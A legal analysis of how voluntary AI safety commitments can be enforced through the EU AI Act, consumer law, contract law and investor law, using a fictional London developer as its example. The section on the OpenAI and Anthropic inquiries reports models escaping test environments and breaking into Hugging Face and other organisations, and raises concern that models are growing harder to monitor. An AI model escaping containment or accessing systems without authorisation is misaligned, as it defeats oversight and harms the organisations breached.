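### Whether a broken commitment can increase a fine

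Under Article 101, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets a fine, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. (The English text accidentally omits the verb "take" and reads "shall also into account commitments".)

There are good reasons to think that signed commitments can only lower a fine. In its guidelines for providers, the Commission says it may reduce a fine if commitments have been implemented, and it does not mention increasing fines for broken ones. Increases would also discourage companies from signing. If two developers skipped the same test and the signatory got the larger fine, a cautious lawyer would advise the next client to follow the code without signing it.

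The wording permits the opposite view because it refers to commitments "made", and a company that broke its commitments still made them. Gravity is a separate factor, and the Commission could treat an infringement as graver if the company had publicly accepted a precaution that it then failed to take.

EU data protection law has a similar provision in Article 83(2)(j) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires regulators to consider adherence to an approved code of conduct when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. The list of factors ends with "any other aggravating or mitigating factor", which implies that those before it can raise or lower a fine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, took this view in its 2023 guidelines on calculating fines. Under the guidelines, following a code may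 reduce the fine, but failing to follow it may increase the fine if the failure is directly relevant to the infringement. The UK kept Article 83(2)(j) in its own version of the GDPR after Brexit.

No prominent GDPR fine has depended on this factor. Regulators usually record it as irrelevant because the company had not joined an approved code, so the Board's position has rarely been tested. GDPR codes for private companies also differ from the GPAI Code because they need an accredited monitoring body that can suspend or exclude members who break the rules. A regulator may decide that this body has already dealt with the problem. The GPAI Code has no such body, so the AI Office would have to respond to a broken commitment itself.

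A broken commitment can probably count against a signatory, though more likely as evidence of negligence or gravity than as a fixed addition to the fine. The London developer would probably lose any reduction linked to external testing, but it might still earn some credit for the parts of the code it did follow. A non-signatory that skipped the same test would not have broken a commitment, but it would not get that credit either, and it would struggle to argue that it didn't know about a code the whole industry had discussed.

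### Commitments that the Commission makes binding

If a company offers measures during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3) and, in return, declare that it has no further grounds for action. Once binding, the measures are much harder to abandon than the code.

| | Signature on the GPAI Code | Commitment under Article 93(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give it | Any provider of a general-purpose AI model | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
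| Content | Measures in a published text, the same for all signatories | Measures the company proposes for a particular risk |
| What gives it effect | The company's signature | A Commission decision |
| Benefit | An easier way to demonstrate compliance | The Commission ends its action |
| Withdrawal | At any time | Not by the company alone |
| Effect of a breach | Loss of the evidence of compliance, and possibly a higher fine for a breach of the Act | The Commission can reopen the case, and may be able to impose a fine for the breach itself |

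Suppose the London developer offered to have an independent body test every future model and the Commission accepted. This would be essentially the same promise the developer made in its safety framework and by signing the code, but it could no longer drop the promise by editing its website or withdrawing its signature. If it released another model untested, the Commission could reopen the case under the Implementing Regulation. The Commission can also reopen a case if the company's information was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

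It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the developer just for breaking the binding commitment. EU competition law expressly allows this, but Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to a failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". The Commission could argue that a commitment becomes such a measure once a decision makes it binding. The developer could reply that it offered the measure without being asked, and that the Implementing Regulation mentions requested measures and binding commitments separately. If the developer is right, the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act, which binding commitments are supposed to make unnecessary.

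### The first year without fines

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office could engage with providers informally but could not compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

The Commission's promise to presume good faith did not suspend the duties. Even so, the Commission would struggle to fine a company for conduct that began and ended before 2 August 2026, because Article 101 did not yet apply and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. A signatory whose failure continued after that date can no longer rely on the presumption of good faith, for example if it still has not introduced a security measure it promised in 2025. Providers of models that predate August 2025 cannot yet be fined for failing to bring those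 models into line with Articles 53 and 55, because they have until 2 August 2027 to do so.

The European Commission announced several sources of information besides the companies' own reports in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (press release IP/26/1714, 30 July 2026). People who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a dedicated channel. An employee of the London developer who knew about the missing test could therefore alert the AI Office before it asked about the test.

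### The August 2026 information requests

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the first requests, of 24 August, had gone to some developers of the most advanced models. Others received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered:

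- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

These subjects overlap heavily with the code's safety and security chapter, so a signatory that has implemented the chapter should have most of the answers on file. The London developer would have trouble with the second question. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

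Mätzler reports that the August documents were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but can fine it for not answering only after a formal decision ordering it to reply. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, with a second request before any fine for failing to respond. Article 101 of the Act does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, so a company that ignored the first request would be relying on the Commission's practice, not the text of the Act.

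The AI Office has a small staff. Virkkunen put it at more than 140 employees, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. With so few evaluators, the office has to rely largely on what companies write about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has also criticised the level of enforcement.

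### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

The first serious test of these powers involves two companies that signed the whole code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

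Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

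*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. But the Commission itself said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, or a fine under Article 101.

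If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies have a strong argument that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought the Hugging Face incident qualified because the company has customers in the EU.

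Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better, at least for a model that was not yet on sale. The official's reading protects Europeans from a danger that legislators probably did not foresee, but it adds a condition about escape that the exemption does not contain. The Commission would have a stronger case if the incidents revealed a weakness in how a company assesses the risks of models it already sells in the EU. It could then treat the escape as evidence of a breach without regulating the test.

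A fine for the escapes alone would also be hard to defend, because they happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission would need to identify a failure that lasted beyond 2 August or a misleading reply to one of its later requests.

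The companies' signatures do not remove either obstacle. The code's safety chapter covers risk throughout a model's life, including its development, so poor containment during a test may well break the code. But if the exemption applies to that test, the Commission has no infringement of the Act to punish, because a promise to follow the code cannot extend the Act to activities that the legislators excluded.

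## Consumer law: when a broken commitment becomes a misleading claim

A company that breaks a voluntary safety commitment may be liable under consumer law if it used the commitment to win or keep customers. This applies whether or not the AI Act requires the promised practice, because the company would be liable for misleading consumers.

### The EU rule on broken codes

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans unfair conduct by businesses towards consumers, and member states apply it through national law. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking a code of conduct is a misleading action if:

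1. the company has undertaken to be bound by the code;
2. the commitment it broke is firm and not just an aspiration;
3. it is possible to verify whether the company kept the commitment;
4. the company indicates in a commercial practice that the code binds it;
5. the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

The fourth condition is that a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. This protects a company that signs a commitment but does not mention it to customers. Joining a list of signatories at a government summit probably does not count as a commercial practice, but citing that list on a subscription page does. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to advise clients to keep safety commitments out of their marketing.

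The fifth condition covers decisions to keep a product or use a right to cancel, as well as decisions to buy. An authority does not have to find a customer who relied on the promise, because the test is how a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer would probably react. When deciding whether to give an AI agent access to their files, such a consumer may well care whether an outsider has tested it, but is much less likely to care which committee reviews the company's risk thresholds.

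### Are the Seoul commitments a code of conduct?

The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by the code". The code must relate to particular commercial practices or business sectors, and rules imposed by a member state's law do not qualify.

The Seoul commitments fit most of the directive's definition of a code of conduct. They are a set of rules for one sector, no member state imposed them, and the companies "undertake" and "commit" to follow them. Calling the text voluntary does not exclude it, because every code under the directive is voluntary. A signatory could argue more plausibly that it never undertook to be bound, because the text lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it gives reasons. No court has decided the point. The text is probably a code that contains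 some commitments too loose to enforce, since the directive's test of firmness applies to each commitment rather than to the code as a whole.

The GPAI Code is a stronger candidate because it contains detailed measures and an executive must sign a form. A company might argue that signing is less than a promise, because the Commission describes it as a signal of "intent to adhere". That argument would be weak if the company had advertised its signature to consumers.

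### The UK version

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the regulations that had implemented the directive in Britain. Its rules on unfair practices apply to conduct since 6 April 2025. Under section 226, a company can commit a misleading action by breaking a requirement in a code it claims to comply with. The requirement must leave the company no discretion, and compliance must be verifiable. As in the EU, the breach must also be likely to change the average consumer's decision. The Seoul text fits the UK definition of a code more easily than the EU one, because the Act requires only an agreement or set of rules that traders choose to be bound by.

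Two differences in wording could help a company in the UK. First, the UK Act's "no discretion" looks stricter than the directive's "firm". A promise to commission an outside test unless the company considers one unnecessary is fairly firm, but it leaves the company a choice. Second, the UK Act applies only if the company "asserts that the trader acts in compliance with that code", whereas under the directive the company need only indicate that the code is binding. Read literally, "we have signed the Seoul commitments" does not assert compliance.

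The CMA appears to read the provision more broadly. Its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), describes a trader that displays the logo of a sustainable-wood code while advertising a product that contains hardwood from endangered rainforests. In this example, the logo is enough, even if the trader never states that it complies with the code. The guidance does not bind the courts, but it indicates which cases the CMA might pursue.

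### Three Seoul promises under these tests

| Promise | Is it firm? | Is it verifiable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep investing in the ability to assess and reduce risks (commitment V) | No. The text sets no amount or type of spending | Hardly, since almost any spending would satisfy it | Too vague for the rule on codes |
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025 | Yes. It specifies a document and a deadline | Yes, by anyone with internet access | Could support a case in the EU or the UK |
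| Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds (commitment IV) | Yes, once the company has set its thresholds | Yes, by an authority that can demand the company's internal assessments | Arguable in the EU, harder in the UK |

The UK wording matters for Commitment IV because the company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so a UK court could find that it has discretion. The authority's case would be strongest if the company released a model after concluding in an internal document that the model exceeded its threshold.

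### The promise of an outside test

The fictional London developer's safety framework promises that an independent body will test every model before release. This promise is firmer than anything in the table because it has no exceptions and a regulator could check it by asking for the test report.

It is less clear whether one company's framework is a "code of conduct". The directive accepts that a single trader may be responsible for writing a code, but its definition refers to "traders" who undertake to be bound, which suggests rules shared by several companies. The two other texts the developer signed do not resolve this problem, because neither requires an outside test for every release.

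An authority could avoid this question by using the general ban on false information, which does not require a code. Article 6(1) of the directive covers false or deceptive information about "the extent of the trader's commitments" and about the results and main features of tests on a product. The UK Act has a similar ban, and the CMA's guidance lists both as examples.

A promise about the future is not false merely because the company later breaks it, and the developer may have meant what it wrote. But when it released the untested model, its website still said that an independent body tests every model before release. From then on, that statement was untrue, and anyone considering the model would have read it. The developer could have avoided this by clearly withdrawing the promise before the release.

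The developer's best remaining defence is that the promise did not affect consumers' decisions. This would be plausible if the promise appeared only in a long technical document, but much less so if the developer repeated it on the sign-up page for an agent that can open and delete a customer's files.

In the UK, the developer could be liable even if a business customer built the agent and the developer never dealt with the consumer directly. *Unfair commercial practices* gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that tells retailers how much recycled material its products contain. The claim must be accurate even though the manufacturer sells nothing to consumers, because it relates to the eventual sale to them. Claims that affect only investors or business customers fall under other rules.

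### False claims to have signed

The EU directive also lists falsely claiming to have signed a code among the practices that are always unfair, so an authority need not show any effect on consumers. The UK has the same ban. Both lists also ban falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed a code or approved a company or its product.

A company that leaves the GPAI Code must therefore stop describing itself as a signatory, and one that has signed a single chapter should say which one. Claiming to be a signatory of the Dumfries House Principles is risky because the Principles probably have no signatories. "Approved by AISI" would be false if AISI had only tested the model.

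In the UK, falsely claiming to have signed a code is a criminal offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. Directors and managers may also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or if it resulted from their neglect. Breaking a code that the company did sign is not an offence in itself, but giving consumers false information can be, so the London developer could face prosecution over the sentence on its website. It would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was due to a mistake or another cause the Act accepts.

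### Orders, fines and compensation

Courts or authorities in EU member states can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. They can also require the company to provide evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The London developer could not provide this evidence because no test report exists.

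National law sets the fines. When authorities in several member states take coordinated action over a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the states concerned.

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first taking it to court. For the London developer, the maximum fine would be €400 million, compared with €120 million under the AI Act. CMS's *Price transparency guidance lands as CMA launches first consumer law investigations* notes that the CMA can also order compensation without going to court. Its first investigations under these powers concerned online pricing, where it is much easier to show an effect on consumers than with a safety framework.

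The directive entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to remedies including compensation, a price reduction or ending the contract, and member states set the conditions for these remedies. In the UK, the 2024 Act provides for new private rights, but the main provisions were not in force in the April 2026 version of the Act. Until the government makes the necessary regulations, the equivalent rights in the earlier regulations continue to apply. Consumers have these rights only if they entered into a contract or made a payment, and the misleading practice was a significant factor in their decision to do so.

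The consumer whose files the agent destroyed could therefore have a claim if the promise of testing helped persuade them to subscribe. These rules would not cover the stranger whose computer system the agent disrupted, because that person had not bought anything.

### Collective actions

Few consumers would sue an AI developer on their own over a monthly subscription. Directive (EU) 2020/1828 allows "qualified entities" approved by a member state, mostly consumer associations, to sue on behalf of many consumers at once. An association that one member state has approved for cross-border cases can also sue in another.

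The association must show that the company infringed one of the EU laws listed in the directive's annex, and that the infringement harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. The list includes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act as well. The association can then seek two kinds of remedy:

- **An order to stop.** It does not have to prove loss, intention or negligence, and individual consumers do not have to join the case.
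- **Redress**, such as compensation, repair or a refund. Each member state decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but those who live in another member state must always opt in.

The directive provides a procedure but no new right to damages. Misleading claims are therefore a better basis for collective compensation than breaches of the AI Act, because consumer law already gives individuals a remedy and the AI Act does not. An association could still use the AI Act to seek an order, for example to stop a developer from supplying a model it had not properly evaluated. The developer would probably object that only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it is uncertain how a court would rule on that objection.

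The directive does not apply in the UK, where the opt-out procedure for collective claims covers only competition law. British consumers depend more heavily on the CMA.

### What happened to Samsung and Armani

Cases about working conditions are the best guide to how courts and authorities might treat AI safety pledges. In France, campaigners spent nine years trying to prove that Samsung's ethical commitments misled consumers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Samsung lawsuit (re misleading advertising & labour rights abuses)*, the campaign group Sherpa and two other organisations filed a complaint in February 2013, arguing that Samsung's claim to be socially responsible was incompatible with reports of unpaid overtime and unsafe conditions at its Chinese suppliers. The prosecutor dismissed the complaint in December 2014. Sherpa and one of its partners summoned Samsung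 to court in 2015 but later withdrew.

A new complaint in 2018 got further. Prosecutors closed it within two months, but Sherpa and ActionAid France took it to an investigating judge, who indicted Samsung's French subsidiary for misleading advertising in April 2019. Samsung denied the accusations and argued that the organisations lacked the official approval they needed to bring such a case. The appeal judges accepted this argument and annulled the indictment in April 2021.

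France's Supreme Court confirmed the result in March 2022 and ordered the campaigners to pay part of Samsung's costs (Sherpa & ActionAid France, *Samsung case on deceptive commercial practices grounds*, 2022). No court decided whether the pledges had misled anyone. A separate complaint by UFC-Que Choisir, a consumer association that does have the approval, was still open then.

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined two Armani companies €3.5 million over ethical and social responsibility statements in their Code of Ethics and on their websites. It found the statements untruthful, unclear and unspecific. Norton Rose Fulbright dates the decision to 29 July 2025 and reports that the authority thought the claims could influence consumers' decisions. Armani said it would appeal, according to Reuters.

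The Armani decision suggests that an AI company cannot rely on vague wording alone. Vagueness is a good defence to the rule on codes, which covers only firm and verifiable commitments, but a vague claim may still breach the general ban on misleading information by giving consumers a false impression. For example, "We never release a model before rigorous independent scrutiny" could be misleading if the only scrutiny was one phone call to an academic on good terms with the company.

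### How well AI companies have kept their promises

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments comes from the United States. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming. They then searched the material each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently, then worked with their co-authors to resolve differences between their scores.

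The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because none of their models produced either.

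The difficulty of scoring may matter more for consumer law than the scores. The two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of their 480 judgements, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main reason. If specialists disagree about whether a company has kept a commitment, an authority will struggle to show that the commitment is firm and verifiable. However, a court or authority can demand internal evidence that the researchers could not see.

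### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians (later 63). It accuses Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking commitment VIII, under which companies explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

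Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a short model card (a document describing a model and its testing) 22 days later and a fuller account of its safety evaluations on 28 April. The fuller account mentioned external testers but did not name them. Google initially said the release was "experimental", although it had already made the model available to all its free users. According to the letter, however, a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

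Google denied breaking its promises. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, adding that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. Google named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that AISI had received the model only after its release. The company told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

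The parliamentarians have a good argument that a safety report should accompany a release, since a report published later is of little use to people already using the model. But commitment VIII sets no deadline, and the Seoul text does not require a company to give a government access before release. Google eventually explained who had tested the model, so the clearest failing was the delay.

A consumer law case would be harder still. Google's statement that it was fulfilling the commitments is the kind of assertion that the UK Act requires, but Google made it five months after the release, in reply to journalists. The CMA would have to show that the statement related to the promotion or supply of Gemini to consumers, and that the average consumer would have acted differently, for example by not using Gemini, on learning that the commitment had been broken. Part of the delay predates 6 April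 2025, when the Act's rules took effect.

The letter asked Google to define deployment, set a timetable for future safety reports and name its outside testers for each release. It did not ask the CMA to intervene. As of 6 December 2026, no EU or UK authority appears to have used consumer law to fine a company, or order it to change its conduct, for breaking an AI safety pledge.

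## Contracts, business customers and investors

Business customers and shareholders generally cannot use consumer law, so they rely on contract law and the rules against misleading investors. Neither normally allows anyone to enforce a voluntary safety commitment directly. But a company that repeats the commitment to a customer or to investors may have to pay compensation if it breaks it or its statement was false.

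### Can anyone sue on the pledge itself?

English law treats a promise as a contract only if the parties intended to create legal relations, the terms are certain enough for a court to apply, and each side gave something in exchange (consideration).

English courts judge whether parties intended to be legally bound by what they said and did. They presume this intention between businesses, but clear wording can rebut the presumption, and the Seoul text calls its commitments voluntary. A claimant's best precedent is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), in which a company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The Court of Appeal made it pay, so a promise to the whole world can be binding. However, unlike the Seoul signatories, the company had named a sum, told customers how to earn it, and announced that it had deposited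 £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious.

*Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989) is a closer comparison. A parent company told a bank that its policy was to ensure that its subsidiary could pay its debts. When the subsidiary collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that the parent had stated its current policy but had not promised to keep it. Safety frameworks often use similar language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, begins by calling the policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

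Some of the Seoul commitments, such as the promise to keep investing in risk management, are too vague for the consumer law rule on breaking codes of conduct. Only these raise a problem under contract law's requirement that terms be certain.

The lack of consideration is harder to overcome, because the governments that announced the commitments gave the companies nothing in exchange. The companies arguably exchanged promises with each other, which can count as consideration, but the text does not present them as a bargain, and only a rival signatory could sue on that basis. Having relied on the pledge does not help a claimant either, because in English law promissory estoppel, the doctrine that protects such reliance, is generally a defence and not a ground for suing.

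A memorandum with AISI more easily meets the requirement of consideration, because the developer gives access and receives test results in return. But such memoranda usually disclaim legal effect, and those that do are not contracts because the parties did not intend to create legal relations.

The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the parties did not intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. The public cannot use the Act to enforce the Seoul commitments, because it applies only to contracts. Even a binding agreement with AISI would probably not identify "everyone whom AI might harm" as a class entitled to sue.

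### Scotland, France and Germany

The requirement of consideration is particular to English law and the systems derived from it. Scots law can enforce a one-sided promise if the person who made it intended to be bound, so a claimant would face one fewer obstacle under Scots law than under English law.

French law also recognises unilateral undertakings, although scholars disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2007, France's Supreme Court held the clothing retailer Camaïeu to an undertaking not to copy a competitor's products. Camaïeu had given it only "morally", but the court found a clear and deliberate intention to be bound. President Trump's description of the White House commitments as "morally binding" would therefore not settle their status in a French court. A claimant would still need to show that intention. Camaïeu had made its promise to one identified competitor about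 one kind of conduct, and the Seoul text is much less specific, so it would probably fail this test too.

German law does not require consideration either, but it normally requires a contract. One exception is a publicly promised reward, which is binding even towards someone who did not know about it.

### Copying the promise into a contract

A business customer can avoid these problems by putting the safety promise in its own contract with the developer. The developer then makes the promise in exchange for payment, and it no longer matters that the original commitment was voluntary.

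Such a promise is often called a warranty. If the developer breaks it, the customer can claim damages without proving that the developer was careless. But if the promise is a warranty in the strict sense, the customer can't end the contract because of the breach, so a customer that wants that right should have it written into the contract. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU banks' contracts with technology suppliers must allow the banks to terminate for a significant breach.

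A public authority can ask bidders in a tender to confirm that they follow a safety framework. If it writes the winner's answer into the contract, it can enforce that answer like any other term. In both the EU and the UK, it may also exclude a bidder that gave misleading information.

A customer that carelessly copies a supplier's voluntary commitment into a contract can end up with less than it expected. If the contract requires compliance with the supplier's policy "as amended from time to time", the supplier can weaken its own obligation, so the customer should specify a version or require its consent to changes. Anthropic, for example, had reached version 3.4 of its scaling policy by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. A supplier can also keep a promise to have a model tested even if the model fails, so the contract should say who counts as an independent tester, what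 they will test and what happens if the result is bad.

### Statements that persuade a customer to sign

A customer may also have a claim if a safety statement persuaded the customer to sign the contract but never became part of it. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that induces someone to make a contract. The customer may be able to cancel the contract, and section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 entitles it to damages unless the developer proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. Under a 1991 Court of Appeal decision, those damages can cover unforeseeable losses.

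Commercial contracts often include a clause in which the customer agrees that it did not rely on earlier statements. A court may refuse to apply the clause if it is unreasonable, and the clause does not protect a company that lied.

A promise is not a statement of fact, but it implies one: that the company intends to keep it. A company that intended to test its models when it promised to has not misrepresented anything by later changing its mind. But if it changes its mind while a customer is still deciding whether to sign a contract, it must correct what it said.

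| What the developer did | Misrepresentation? | Breach of a warranty that every model will be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to test every model, then openly dropped the policy before a new customer signed | No | Yes, towards existing customers whose contracts contain the promise, once it releases an untested model |
| Dropped the policy but left the promise on its website | Yes, towards customers who rely on it to sign afterwards | Yes, once it releases an untested model |
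| Never meant to test every model | Yes, from the start, and possibly fraud | Yes, once it releases an untested model |

The wording of a progress report can matter for the same reason. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. "Meeting" is a claim about the present that could be false, whereas "working towards" commits the company to much less.

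### The London developer and the bank

Suppose a bank pays the fictional London developer €2 million a year for access to its models. English law governs the contract, which includes the safety framework's promise that an independent body will test every model before release. The bank builds an agent on the new, untested model, and this is the agent that destroys the consumer's files.

The developer has broken the contract. Because it promised this customer an independent test, it cannot argue that its framework was voluntary, that the Seoul commitments did not require the test or that its internal testing was excellent.

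The amount of damages depends mainly on whether the test would have revealed the fault. If it probably would have, the bank can claim the cost of compensating the consumer and repairing its own systems, provided these losses were reasonably foreseeable when the parties signed. If the test would have missed the fault, the bank would have suffered those losses anyway, but it might still recover the difference in value between a tested and an untested model. If access to the untested model was worth only €1.7 million a year, the difference would be €300,000 a year.

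The contract may also limit the developer's liability, often to a year's fees. With such a cap, a bank that paid €2 million a year and lost €10 million would recover only €2 million. A court would probably uphold a cap that two large businesses had negotiated.

A misrepresentation claim would add little if the bank signed years earlier, when the developer was still having every model tested and meant to continue. It would matter much more if the bank signed after the untested release, relying on the website's statement that an independent body tests every model. The bank could then try to cancel the contract as well as claim damages.

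The consumer could enforce the developer's warranty to the bank only if the contract gave the bank's customers that right, and commercial contracts usually exclude it. The consumer may have a claim against the bank under their own contract with it, and the bank could then try to recover the cost from the developer.

### Where the developers' shares trade

UK and EU investor law depends heavily on where a company's securities trade. Most leading developers, or their parent companies, have their shares in the United States or Asia:

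| Developer | Where its shares, or its parent's, trade |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nasdaq |
| IBM | New York Stock Exchange |
| xAI | United States, through SpaceX |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea, with depositary receipts in London |
| Naver | South Korea |
| Zhipu.ai | Hong Kong |
| OpenAI | Not listed |

SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as xAI's owner, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Until it lists, its investors depend mainly on the warranties in their investment contracts and on the law of misrepresentation.

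A European who buys shares on Nasdaq would normally have to sue under American securities law. UK and EU rules can still apply to securities that also trade in Europe and to shares that a company offers to the public there.

### Misleading shareholders in the UK

Section 90A and Schedule 10A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* require a company to compensate investors who bought, kept or sold its securities in reliance on misleading published information and lost money as a result. The schedule, as introduced by *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Liability of Issuers) Regulations 2010*, covers securities that trade on a UK market with the company's consent, and those of companies whose home state is the UK. William Fry's *Additional Liability to Investors* (2010) explains that it applies wherever the company was incorporated, and to debt and depositary receipts as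 well as shares. Samsung therefore appears to be the Seoul signatory most clearly exposed, and an American developer could also be exposed if it listed bonds in London.

The company is liable for a false statement only if a person with managerial responsibility, usually a director, knew that it was untrue or misleading or was reckless about whether it was. If the London developer were listed there and its annual report repeated the claim about independent testing, an investor would have to show that a director, and not only the engineers, knew about the missing test or did not care whether the claim was true.

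The company must also have published the statement through a recognised channel, such as the news services listed companies use for official announcements. A safety framework that appears only on the company's website does not count unless the company announced through such a channel that it was available there.

Investors must also have relied on the information. In 2024, the High Court struck out claims against Barclays by investors who had not read its published information and had relied only on the share price to reflect it. In 2025, another judge allowed similar claims against Standard Chartered to proceed, so the point is unsettled. Few investors will be able to say that they bought shares because of a company's statement about AI testing.

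Schedule 10A to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* excludes most other claims based on the same published information. Investors can still sue for breach of contract or under the Misrepresentation Act, and the company can still face civil penalties and prosecution.

### Market abuse and prospectuses

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and the UK's post-Brexit version of it ban spreading false or misleading information that is likely to give false signals about a security's price. A company can breach the ban if it ought to have known that the information was false, which is easier to prove than the knowledge or recklessness that Schedule 10A requires.

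The ban can also cover securities that trade on a European venue without the company's involvement, as the shares of large American technology companies commonly do in Germany. A false safety claim made in California could therefore be market manipulation in the EU if it was likely to mislead investors about the securities' price. EU member states must set the maximum fine for a company at 15% of its annual turnover or higher, and 15% would be €600 million for the London developer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can impose an unlimited fine.

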